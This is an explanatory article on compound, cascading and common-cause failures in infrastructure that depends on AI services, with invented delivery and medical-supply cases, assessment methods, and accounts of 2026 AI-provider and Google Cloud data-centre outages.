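# Compound failures in AI systems embedded in infrastructure

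## What a compound failure is

A compound failure is a system failure caused by two or more faults or other abnormal conditions that occur together, none of which would have caused it alone. Engineers knew the problem in power grids and nuclear plants long before anyone installed AI there. It now concerns AI too, because electricity companies, hospitals and warehouses use AI services, which themselves depend on cloud software, data centres, power, networks, spare parts and people.

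An invented delivery company uses an AI service to assign parcels to vans and plan their routes every night. The service runs on one server, with a second on standby. Three weeks ago the standby server's password for the road-map database expired, and nobody noticed because the standby had no work to do. Tonight a cooling fan in the first server seizes, and the server shuts itself down to protect its chips. The standby can't get into the road-map database, so the company has no routes and the vans stay in the yard in the morning. If only the fan had failed, the company would have lost a minute or so, and the expired password alone would have done no harm before someone renewed it.

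### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in one part, whether or not it stops that part from working. A latent fault, like the expired password, has no visible effect until other conditions occur. A failure occurs when a part or system stops delivering the service required of it.

Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on which system is being described. The first server failed, but for the planning service as a whole this was only a fault, because a standby was there to take over. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that set out a common vocabulary for the field, defines the terms this way. A fault produces an error, which is an incorrect internal state that may lead to failure. Many errors go no further, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before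 using it. If an error affects the service a part delivers, the part has failed, and its failure is a new fault for whatever depends on it.

Engineering standards use the opposite order, in which a failure leads to a fault. The entry *fault* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a fault as an inability to perform as required and describes a failure as the event that results in a fault. The order of Avižienis and colleagues is more convenient for compound failures because it allows for a defect that has not yet stopped anything.

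The sources also differ, though less, over latent faults. The Electropedia entry *latent fault* (2024) covers any fault that has not become apparent, and includes a note that preventive maintenance or a system failure can reveal it. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "dormant fault" for a fault that is not yet producing errors. A fault can produce errors and still go unnoticed, as when a damaged sensor reads two degrees low for a year. An assessor who checks only whether the service is running will miss both kinds of fault.

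The faults in a compound failure can begin at different times, as long as their effects overlap. The longer a latent fault goes undiscovered, the more time there is for a second fault to overlap with it. For three weeks, a single seized fan would have stopped the delivery company. A weekly test of the standby would have cut that exposure to seven days at most.

The conditions that combine to cause a compound failure don't all have to be defects. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the design faults left in large, complex software become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, and that some faults appear only when load passes a certain level. An ordinary busy night can therefore combine with an existing fault to cause a failure. They also say that investigators often trace system failures to several coexisting faults, but they don't give a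 figure.

### Compound failures, cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes the next, so a single fault can start it. Suppose the pump that circulates cooling water through a data centre stops. The room heats up, the servers shut down, route planning halts and the vans have no instructions. Definitions differ mainly in how far the failure has to spread. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* includes definitions from two European research projects, which require a disruption in one infrastructure to cause a failure in a second, and from Alberta's electricity system operator, which applies the word to the uncontrolled, successive loss of elements within a grid.

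In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from one shared cause. *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, takes its definition from an ISO standard and adds that the failures "are not consequences of each other", which distinguishes them from a cascade. In the classic example, from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001, reproduced in a Penn State World Campus course on health-care infrastructure), an electrical line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. The current in the line doesn't affect the messages in the cable, but damage to the bridge can cut both.

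A shared cause is less visible in software. The definition that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, uses for digital control systems includes the case where a specific event triggers a single systematic fault and two or more components fail at once. If the delivery company installs the same program on both its servers, and the program has a latent fault that makes it mishandle 29 February, both servers will crash on the same night because of that shared fault.

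The opening case had neither feature, since the fan fault did not cause the password fault and the two had no shared cause. But one incident can fit all three categories, because "compound" refers to what the system failure required, "common-cause" to where the faults came from, and "cascade" to how one failure led to another. For example, a flood might carry away a bridge, and with it a data centre's power line and the cable that carries its alarms. The backup generator starts, but a clogged fuel filter stops it after ten minutes. The technician who could have changed the filter receives no alarm. Cooling stops, then the servers, then every service that runs on them. The losses of the line and the cable have a common cause, the shutdown is a cascade, and the whole failure is compound because the flood would have done little harm if the filter had been clean.

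Simultaneous failures therefore do not prove a cascade. In fact, the ISO definition of a common-cause failure requires the failures to occur within a relatively short time. A clear order of events does not prove a cascade either. If the power line under the bridge breaks four seconds before the fibre cable, the logs will show a power failure followed by a network failure, just as they would if the first had caused the second. To establish a cascade, an investigator also needs evidence of a dependency, for example that the network equipment drew its power from that line and had no battery.

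Similar symptoms suggest a shared cause but don't prove it. Avižienis and colleagues note that faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors and independent faults usually produce distinct ones, though there are exceptions to both. The diagnosis affects which equipment is worth buying. A battery for the network equipment would interrupt a cascade from the power supply, but it would not help if the network cable were lying in the river.

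### The layers beneath an AI service

A layer is one level of the stack that supports an AI service. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides the stack into eleven layers: hardware, power, system software, AI frameworks (the libraries on which developers build models), models, data, applications, execution, monitoring, learning and, at the top, "agentic" AI that plans and acts over many steps. This list leaves out the human operator and the physical process that the AI serves, which matter as much as the other layers in infrastructure. The stack below, ordered from the bottom up, includes both, lists cooling and networks separately, and merges some of the software layers.

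| Layer | What it provides | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity from the grid, batteries and generators | A battery that no longer holds its charge |
| Cooling | Removal of heat from chips and power equipment | A seized fan or pump |
| Chips and other hardware | Processing, memory and storage | A memory bit that flips from 0 to 1 |
| Networks | Links between servers, data centres and the customer's site | A cut fibre cable |
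| Cloud and system software | Operating systems, drivers, the allocation of work to machines | A driver that does not match the chip |
| Data | The readings, maps and orders that the model takes in | A map that omits a closed road |
| Model and application | A forecast, plan, answer or command | A model trained on conditions that no longer hold |
| Operator | Acceptance, correction or refusal of the output | An alarm missed after many false ones |
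| Physical process | The grid, ward or warehouse itself | A spare part that is out of stock |

Monitoring is better treated as separate from the stack than as one of its levels, because it has to cover every level. It can also have latent faults.

Faults can spread up or down the stack. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) expect upward cascades to be more common because the upper layers cannot work without the lower ones, but they offer no count of incidents to support this structural argument. Downward cascades happen when decisions at the top strain the layers below, for instance when a planning agent repeats a failed request thousands of times and overloads the servers.

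In infrastructure, the top of the stack can also connect back to the bottom. An AI service that helps run an electricity grid may draw its power from that grid, so a bad recommendation could disturb the supply to the machines that produced it. Penn State World Campus gives an older example of the same loop from Rinaldi and colleagues, in which a railway and a coal-fired power station each supply something the other needs.

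Layers can also connect organisations that have no other connection. In *SoK*, a survey of security risks from AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels among an AI system's dependencies. They warn that compromising these can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risk. They are concerned with attacks, but a defective update sent in good faith to two electricity companies would also expose both to the same failure.

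### Unavailable services and wrong outputs

An AI service can fail by stopping, which Avižienis and colleagues call a halt failure, or by giving wrong outputs while it keeps running, which they call a content failure. They also recognise timing failures, in which the content may be right but arrives too early or too late, such as correct delivery routes that arrive at noon for vans that leave at 6 a.m.

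They then distinguish failures that trigger a warning from failures that don't. A halted service is usually easy to detect, since the screen is blank or the request gets no reply. A wrong output may have the same format as a right one and arrive just as promptly, so detecting it requires checking the content. The checking mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real fault.

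The same physical fault can lead to either outcome. A memory error may crash a server. Lin and Zhang point out that it may also silently corrupt a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, causing systematic misclassifications. Their example is hospital graphics chips whose corrupted memory distorts the analysis of MRI scans, though they cite no actual incident.

The outage in the opening case depended on a design choice. If the programmers had set the standby server to use its last saved map whenever it could not reach the database, the expired password would not have caused an outage. The company would have received routes on time, but from a map three weeks old, and some of the vans might have driven to a bridge that had since closed. Whether outdated data is better than none depends on what the system is used for. A three-week-old road map is still mostly accurate, but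 power grid readings that old are useless, and an operator who took them for current ones would be worse off than with a blank screen.

### Redundancy, failover and availability zones

The usual defence against losing a part is redundancy, meaning spare parts or paths that take over when others fail. Failover, the switch of work from the failed part to the spare, depends on something detecting the failure and on the spare having the access, data and capacity to do the job. At the delivery company, the work switched to the spare, but the spare could not do it.

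Failover also works much better when a server stops replying than when it gives wrong answers. A simple health check tests only whether a server replies, so a server that returns bad routes will pass. Even if a check catches the bad routes, switching to a spare may not help, because a spare with the same model and data will probably produce them too.

Cloud companies sell redundancy as availability zones, which are sections of a cloud region designed to fail separately from each other. *Availability Zones*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines a zone as one or more data centres with independent power and networking. Zones in a region are within about 100 kilometres of each other, close enough to copy data between them in a few milliseconds but far enough apart that a single fire, flood or loss of utility power is meant to affect only one.

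The customer still has to use more than one zone. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* advises treating each zone as a single failure domain, meaning that all of it may go down at once. A virtual machine in one zone becomes unavailable if a hardware failure interrupts that zone, according to Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages*. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon EC2* says that customers can design applications to fail over automatically between zones, but a customer who rents machines in only one zone does not have this failover.

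The shared events that AWS lists are physical: power, water, fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. Distance protects well against those, but not against a faulty program that the customer has installed in every zone, or a corrupted record, which fast copying will carry to the second zone almost as soon as it appears in the first. The Electropedia entry *common cause failures* (2015) says that the potential for such failures reduces the effectiveness of redundancy. Reliability engineers measure this with the beta factor, the share of a part's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with its spare.

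One way to lower that share is to make the spare deliberately different, an option noted in the Electropedia entry *redundancy* (2015). The delivery company could use a simpler route planner from another supplier, or yesterday's routes on paper. Either would give worse plans on an ordinary night but would not share the main program's bugs.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

How far a wrong output spreads depends partly on whether a person decides what to do with it before it affects a physical process. In 2025, staff at Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California were using Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, to search the plant's technical documents. They read what it finds and decide what to do. In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the movement of robots in its warehouses, and expected it to cut their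 travel time by 10 percent. Amazon had by then deployed a million robots, far too many for anyone to approve each route, so in practice DeepFleet acts without human approval.

A human decision is weaker protection than it may appear. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose incidents. It recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and the operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. In their scenario, an attacker has tampered with the assistant's sources, but an out-of-date manual could lead to the same recommendation, and the operator would have just as little time to question it.

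## Defining the failure and mapping dependencies

An assessor begins by precisely defining one system failure, called the top event. Nobody can estimate the probability that an AI service will "go wrong", because two people reviewing the same events may disagree about whether it did. The definition also determines which dependencies matter and which outages the assessor can ignore.

### Stating the top event

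The failure statement needs a service, a threshold and a duration. "The hospital loses power" specifies only a service. "The operating theatres have no electricity for more than ten seconds" is better. If the standby generator can start within ten seconds, a mains failure alone is not the top event, and the assessor has to examine the generator too. If the equipment could tolerate only half a second without power, the generator would start too late, and the assessor would examine batteries instead.

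The worked example is an invented medical-supply distributor that delivers dressings, insulin and dialysis fluid to clinics and patients' homes. Orders for the next day close at 2 p.m. Planning software then sends the orders, with data on roads and vans, to an AI model hosted by an outside provider. The model returns a plan that assigns each order to a van and sequences the stops. A dispatcher checks the plan and releases it to the warehouse, where staff load the vans overnight. If the first provider doesn't answer, the software sends the same request to a second provider. If that fails too, the dispatchers can plan by hand, which takes about three hours. The warehouse needs the plan by 6 p.m., so the planning window is four hours.

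The top event is that the distributor has no usable plan by the end of the planning window. The service is the delivery plan, and the threshold is that the plan must be usable, meaning that it includes every urgent order, respects the vans' load limits and the drivers' legal hours, and puts refrigerated goods in refrigerated vans. A plan that wastes some mileage is still usable, but one that puts insulin in an unrefrigerated van is not, even if the dispatcher released it without noticing. If the distributor counted every released plan as usable, its records would show the days when the AI stopped but miss the days when it produced a faulty plan.

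In this example, the duration is a deadline. An outage at midnight doesn't count as a failure, and neither does one from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. if a good plan arrives at 3.15. But dispatchers who need three hours to plan by hand have an earlier deadline within the window. They must start by 3 p.m., and after that the distributor depends on one of the providers recovering. The window also sets the unit for the probability, which the assessor estimates as the chance of failure per day's planning.

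The distributor could have chosen a wider top event, such as a patient going without supplies for a day. That would be closer to what people care about, but the analysis would also have to cover roads, drivers, manufacturers and the stock each patient keeps at home. The narrower event is easier to analyse, but the assessor needs to write down what it leaves out, such as snow preventing every delivery even though the distributor had a perfect plan at 6 p.m.

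### Drawing up the dependency table

The assessor can find the dependencies by tracing each input to a recent plan back to its source, then doing the same for whatever that source needed. Invoices help because they list suppliers that the planning office may overlook. The table below has a separate column for each way of producing a plan, so that shared dependencies are easy to see.

| Dependency | First provider | Second provider | Planning by hand | Example of a latent fault |
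|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order list | Needed | Needed | Needed | The spare copy stopped updating a month ago |
| Road and van data | Needed | Needed | Partly, since dispatchers know the roads | The list includes a van that is at the garage |
| Planning software | Needed | Needed | Not needed | The rule for switching providers contains a bug |
| Identity services, which check logins and software keys | Needed | Needed | Needed to open the order list | The key for the second provider has expired |
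| Internet connection | Needed | Needed | Not needed if the order list is on site | The spare line runs through the same duct |
| Provider's cloud and data centres | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Both providers rent space at one site |
| Electricity at the depot | Needed | Needed | Needed | The generator's starter battery is flat |
| Telephones | To reach the provider's support staff | To reach the provider's support staff | To settle queries with clinics and call in staff | The telephones use the internet connection |
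| Staff | One dispatcher to check the plan | One dispatcher to check the plan | Three dispatchers who can plan by hand | Only one of them has done it this year |
| Fuel | For the generator and the vans | For the generator and the vans | For the generator and the vans | The tank gauge reads high |

If all three ways of planning rely on the same item, losing it could disable them all at once. Electricity is an obvious example, and telephones are a less obvious one. If the office telephones use the internet connection, a broken line cuts off both providers and also stops the dispatchers from ringing clinics while they plan by hand. Fuel matters because the generator needs it in a power cut, and because a plan for twenty vans is unusable if there is only enough diesel for eight.

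The assessor should also note how long planning can continue without each item. A computer without a battery stops as soon as mains power fails, but a missed fuel delivery might not affect the depot for three days.

Some rows, such as "Identity services", need splitting once the assessor knows more. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 database restarts stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT and the API platform, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. People who had already logged in could carry on, and the restarts did not directly affect requests from software. The distributor's planning software would probably have kept working that day, but a dispatcher who tried to log in and check the account might have been locked out. Four days later, an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service, and OpenAI reported that authentication and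 the requests that depended on it failed across ChatGPT, the API platform and the coding tool Codex. "Identity services" in the table therefore covers at least two dependencies, one for people and one for software, which can fail separately or together.

### Three ways to find scenarios

The table lists what could fail but not which combinations of faults lead to the top event. Engineers have several methods for finding those combinations, each good at catching some that the others miss.

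Failure mode and effects analysis goes through the system part by part. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would find out. Many companies then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. The method is thorough, and people using it have to consider dull items such as starter batteries. At the distributor, though, it would understate the risk. An outage at the first provider has a mild effect because the second takes over, and an expired key for the second provider has no effect while the first is working. The analyst gives both a low severity score, and no line of the worksheet covers both happening at once. Multiplying the scores can also hide differences between risks. Scores of 9, 2 and 2 give 36, and so do 3, 3 and 4, although the first set might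 describe a rare disaster and the second a regular nuisance.

A fault tree handles combinations better because the analyst starts from the top event and works backwards. At each step, the analyst lists the possible causes of the event above and marks whether any one of them is enough or all must occur together. For the distributor, the upper part of the tree would look like this.

- There is no usable plan at 6 p.m. Either of these is enough:
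  - A dispatcher releases an unusable plan and nobody notices in time.
  - Nobody has a plan to release. This requires all of the following:
    - The first provider returns no plan, because of an outage there or a broken internet connection at the depot.
    - The second provider returns no plan, because of an outage there, an expired key or a broken internet connection at the depot.
    - The dispatchers do not finish a plan by hand, because too few of them can do it, the order list is unavailable or they start too late.

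The provider outage and the expired key now appear in the same part of the tree. The tree also shows that the second provider and the dispatchers' skill give no protection against a bad plan that somebody has already released, since nobody will use them. The broken internet connection appears twice, and the analyst must mark both entries as the same event. Otherwise, anyone who later calculates a probability from the tree will treat them as two independent failures.

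A fault tree contains only the causes the analyst thought of. It also represents timing and partial failures poorly, because each event in a standard tree either happens or doesn't. "They start too late" is a single line in the tree, but it could be the distributor's most likely way to fail, and the tree doesn't show why sensible people would start late.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is more useful for that question. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, with the commands they give and the information they get back, then considers how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command when the system needs it, or give it when it would cause harm. The command might also come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it might stop too soon or go on too long. Finally, the analyst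 works out why a controller would do any of this.

One command at the distributor is the shift supervisor's order to start planning by hand, which is unsafe if it comes after 3 p.m. The supervisor might delay because the first provider's status page shows progress, or because the second provider is accepting requests, though it has not yet returned anything. Giving the order can also cause trouble if two dispatchers start planning by hand, the first provider recovers, and a third dispatcher releases that provider's plan. The warehouse could then have two plans and load half the vans from each. Every machine and person has done what the procedure required, so an analyst looking for broken parts would not find this scenario.

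STPA produces no probabilities, and it can generate a long list of unsafe commands without ranking them by priority. It also covers worn-out equipment less thoroughly than a part-by-part analysis does. The fault tree is the best framework for the distributor because the aim is to estimate a probability. The part-by-part worksheet can supply many of the causes at the bottom of the tree, and STPA is worth the effort for the few decisions about when to switch between planning methods.

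### The outages of 3 September 2026

None of these methods will find a dependency that nobody at the distributor knows about, and many such dependencies are inside its suppliers. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three rival AI services had outages at the same time: Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. The times below are Pacific and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), except Grok's starting time, which comes from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

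| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.23 a.m. | 9.16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6.30 a.m. | 10.05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 7.43 a.m. | Routing fix at 8.17 a.m., then further errors | A routing error |

The 93 minutes match the time from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's. Counting only the routing error at OpenAI gives 34 minutes. Both figures also depend on what counts as an outage. Anthropic and OpenAI reported raised error rates, which means some requests still succeeded. A call centre that sends thousands of requests an hour would have been badly disrupted, but the distributor needs only one good plan a day and might have got it by retrying.

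Memphis is the most obvious candidate for a shared cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic rents computing capacity there. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, lists Anthropic as the user of that site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding tool Cursor as the users of a second Memphis site.

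One fault in Memphis could therefore have affected both Claude and Grok, whose outages began within about seven minutes of each other. However, SpaceXAI did not say which site had failed, and Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue involved Memphis. Anthropic also runs Claude on capacity from other companies, including Amazon. There is even less reason to include ChatGPT, because Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either site. ITPro found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that services were normal. Nobody has established a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concludes that the timing may have been a coincidence, or that the services may share a dependency that does not appear on public status pages.

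Some people on X suggested another link, which ITPro also reported. When Claude and Grok went down, their users may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. But this is conjecture, and testing it would require knowing how many requests reached ChatGPT that morning and where they came from. OpenAI's own explanation was a routing error, which can overload servers without any extra users. On 14 July, OpenAI had changed its routing settings in a way that sent too much web traffic to too few servers, and ChatGPT users saw errors for about 40 minutes. If the conjecture turned out to be right, a backup provider would offer less protection, because the failure of the first provider would make the failure of the second more likely.

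As CircleID points out, separate failures in the same few hours can hurt a company that relies on switching providers about as much as one shared failure would. Cursor, which offers models from several companies, blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Users also complained about Google's Gemini. Google did not confirm a general outage but did report a problem with newly created API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. A company that signed up for Gemini that morning as a replacement might have found that its new key didn't work.

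Suppose the distributor had used Claude as its first provider and Grok as its second, and its planning window had opened just as Claude's trouble began. Both providers may have been relying on the same city. If none of the distributor's requests had succeeded until Claude recovered, it would have had 67 minutes left in the window, probably enough for a model to produce a plan and a dispatcher to check it. But the last chance to start planning by hand would have passed almost two hours before Claude recovered, and the supervisor would have had little information for deciding whether to take it. For example, OpenAI's public record of its own outage that day moved from "investigating" to "monitoring" to "resolved", with no estimate of when service would return.

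Other outages have lasted longer than the whole window. On 23 July, some of OpenAI's customers had trouble between 7.44 a.m. and 2.26 p.m., with a partial recovery in between. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system had included more network devices than intended, and the provider's automatic defences against attack then started to drop ordinary traffic. OpenAI's account does not name the provider, so customers cannot tell from it whether their backup services use the same one.

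Even a correct map goes out of date. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Memphis sites, under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that when Anthropic filed its own prospectus that autumn, it expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was ready. An assessor who drew up the distributor's table in April and reviewed it once a year would have missed the arrangement.

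### Questions for suppliers

Much of this information must come from the suppliers. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when providers leave the cause of overlapping failures unclear, customers cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely a repeat is. Some suppliers will refuse to answer, perhaps for good security reasons. If two of them won't say where they run their models, the assessor should allow for the possibility that they share a site. The distributor could start with these questions.

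1. At which sites do you run the model we use, and who owns them? If the largest site stopped, could the others handle all our requests?
2. Which cloud, network and identity suppliers do you have in common with our other provider? If you can't tell us, would you tell an independent assessor who has put the same question to them?
3. Which services have to work before you will accept a request from our software? Does a key that we already hold depend on the same services as a new one?
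4. How many requests have to fail before your status page shows an outage, and how long does that usually take?
5. If a rival's customers all moved to you in one afternoon, would we keep our capacity?
6. How much notice will you give us before you move our work to another site or change a major supplier?
7. After an outage, when will you tell us the cause, and will you name the supplier if the fault was theirs?

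The telephone and fuel companies belong on the list too. The distributor should ask its telephone company whether the office lines share a duct or an exchange with the internet connection. It should ask the fuel supplier which customers come first in a shortage, and whether its pumps work in a power cut.

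## Following a power fault

Once the dependency table is complete, the assessor can use it to trace how a fault would spread. Power is the natural place to start because every other layer needs it. Large data centres usually protect their supply with two grid connections, batteries for the first minutes of a power cut and diesel generators for the hours after that. On 20 October 2026, Google lost a London data centre that had all of these and a third grid connection.

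### The London outage

The data centre served one of the three availability zones in Google's London cloud region. Google Cloud (2026) described its power supply in a final report on 4 November. Two cables from the utility, feeds A and B, could each carry the whole site. Staff could also connect a standby supply by hand. The batteries lasted about five minutes, which was intended to be long enough for the generators to start. A programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and operates switches, was meant to start them. A second controller stood by in case the first broke down.

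A generator test on 14 October revealed a problem on the feed B side. Staff opened feed B's circuit breaker for the repair, which left feed A as the only supply. At 6.53 a.m. on 20 October (still the evening of the 19th in California), an underground cable outside the site failed and feed A lost power.

The generators should then have started, but the voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live. The controller's program did not check whether the breaker was open, so it treated feed B as a healthy supply and did not start the generators, even though no power from feed B could reach the servers. The second controller ran the same program and read the same sensors, so it didn't start them either.

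In effect, the program followed the first of these rules when it needed the second.

- Start the generators if feed A has no voltage and feed B has no voltage.
- Start the generators if feed A has no voltage or its breaker is open, and feed B has no voltage or its breaker is open.

The two rules give different results only when a breaker is open and the line behind it is live, which is normal during a repair. The generator test six days earlier did not expose the fault, but Google did not say how staff had started the generators in that test.

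Staff tried to transfer the site to another supply remotely through the controller, but the false reading blocked that too. They then turned to the standby connection. The servers lost power at 7.00, and the standby supply came on at 7.54.

Power reached the server halls at 8.20, but most customers had to wait hours longer. Storage devices that had lost power without shutting down properly needed time to recover, and engineers held back other services that might have made things worse. Google's cloud services were fully available again at 12.11, apart from some virtual machines, and 99.5 percent of those were healthy by 1.08 p.m. The medical-supply distributor could probably fit an 80-minute power cut into its four-hour planning window, but not an outage of more than five hours, most of which came after the power was back.

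### From one zone to its neighbours

Customers who rented machines only in the zone without power lost them, as they should have expected. Unexpectedly, some customers in the other two zones also had trouble. Google gave two main reasons for this.

One was redirected demand. From 7.09, automatic failover sent work from the dark zone to the other two, where it used up the available computing capacity. Databases were slow to switch over, and some customers could not start replacement machines. (An overload of this kind can also feed on itself, which is the subject of the next section.)

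The other was the control plane, the software that creates, moves and keeps track of customers' workloads. Parts of the London region's control plane still sent requests to catalogues in the zone that had lost power, and waited until the requests timed out. A customer with nothing in that zone could therefore be unable to start a job in a working zone.

The clearest case of a hidden dependency was Apigee X, a Google service that manages traffic between companies' software. Its database keeps three copies of its data, each meant for a different zone, and needs two of them to agree before it can work. A scheduling error had put two copies in the zone that lost power, so the database stopped and Apigee X returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes, longer than the main outage. Only a small number of server clusters had this problem. An assessor would have been reassured to learn that there were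 three copies, and would have found the problem only by asking where they were.

Failover also had faults. Some disks that Google copies between zones did not switch properly because the detection system had not been built to recognise the unusual sequence in which the zone failed. Databases on those disks were stuck until the disks recovered, while similar databases on unaffected disks switched at once. In AlloyDB, another database service, some failovers began up to 95 minutes late because notice of the zone's failure was delayed. Bigtable worked as designed. It automatically switched customers with copies in other zones to those copies wherever there was enough capacity, so losing a zone did not necessarily disrupt service in the rest of the region.

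Google's reports are inconsistent about whether the outage affected Vertex AI Prediction, through which customers send data to a model and get its output. The interim report of 27 October listed it among the products with problems outside the zone that lost power, but a longer list in the same report omitted it, as did the final report. Google did not explain whether the first mention was an error. The final report does list two other AI services, Speech-to-Text and the chatbot builder Dialogflow CX, so it is reasonable to say that the outage reached AI services. The report does not give the number of failed requests for either.

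The effects on ordinary life are better known. According to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card for several hours, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales went down. The outage may also have disrupted the parcel companies DPD and Royal Mail.

### What would have stopped each step

It helps to separate the trigger (the cable fault) from the latent faults, the maintenance that exposed them and the routes by which the trouble spread. For each step, the table gives at least one change that might have stopped it, but every change has a drawback or a gap. Google has announced some of these changes but not others.

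| Step | Type | A change that might have stopped it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cable failed outside the site | Trigger | None that Google controls | Cables will fail again |
| Feed B was open for repair | Maintenance state | Cut feed A on purpose before the repair, to see whether the generators start | The test could itself cause an outage |
| The controllers treated feed B as healthy | Latent fault | Check the breaker's position, or put the sensors on the site's side of it | Engineers must find every site with the same fault |
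| The controller blocked the remote transfer | The same latent fault | A manual override that does not use the controller | Staff could connect two supplies that must stay apart |
| The batteries ran out | Time limit | A practised way to start the generators by hand within five minutes | Staff have little time to work out what is wrong |
| The other zones filled up | Spread | More spare capacity | Idle machines are expensive |
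| Control software waited for the dark zone | Spread | Working copies of the catalogues in every zone | The copies can disagree |
| Apigee X lost its majority | Latent fault, then spread | A strict rule of one copy per zone | While a zone is down, the rule prevents a third copy elsewhere |

Correcting the controllers' program would have been the cheapest change, and it would probably have kept the data centre running that morning. But before the fault, an assessor would have had no particular reason to suspect that program, and a fire or flood could have taken the same zone offline. The last three changes in the table are useful whatever the cause.

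A third controller of the same design would not have helped, but a different kind of backup might have, such as a simple relay that starts the generators when voltage disappears on the site's side of the breakers.

Longer-lasting batteries might also have worked, but they would have needed to last about an hour, because the standby supply arrived 61 minutes after the cable fault. Google instead rewrote the emergency procedure to cover starting the generators and changing supplies by hand before the batteries run out, and staff now practise it twice a shift. It also reconfigured the controllers, froze planned maintenance at similar sites, and set a deadline of 15 November to check controllers of the same kind worldwide.

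The repair was not a mistake, since leaving feed B's fault alone would also have been risky. But once the breaker opened, the site depended on one cable and on generators that nobody knew would fail to start. An assessor should ask which protections remain during maintenance and whether anyone has tested them in that arrangement.

### The Dutch outage

Three months earlier, a much smaller disturbance had disabled part of a data centre in the Netherlands for longer. On 15 July, Pacific time, the utility voltage dropped for three milliseconds, and protective breakers disconnected both of the site's power feeds. Google Cloud's final report (2026) describes two separate chains of events that followed.

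The first failure was electrical. The site's backup units combine a diesel engine with a heavy spinning machine that supplies power while the engine starts. The unit on side B took over without interruption, but the one on side A failed because its electrical components were faulty. Three rows of equipment then had to switch from feed A to feed B. Two switched successfully, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost both supplies. Google blamed a "load deployment discrepancy" and was still investigating. The phrase may mean that the row held more equipment than planned.

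The second chain of failures affected cooling. The chillers still had power, but their controller had dropped offline during the disturbance and failed to restart the pumps that circulate chilled water. Without water flow, the chillers shut down. A spare cooling system was out of use because of construction. By the time the hall reached 44°C, about two hours after the voltage drop, some machines had shut themselves down. Staff restored cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control, but temperatures did not return to normal until almost five hours after the disturbance. The service interruptions lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes in total.

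Both outages combined a brief or local fault on the grid, a small controller that failed to start large equipment, and a spare that was out of service for planned work. Staff in London had only minutes before the batteries ran out, whereas the hall in the Netherlands took hours to overheat and the remedy was a switch on the pumps. Google did not say when staff discovered that the pumps had stopped. An alarm on the water flow might have saved more machines than an alarm on the room temperature, since the water stops before the room heats up.

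The site's operator has since connected a portable battery to the chillers' controllers. That would probably have prevented the overheating in July, but the third row would still have lost power.

### When data centres disturb the grid

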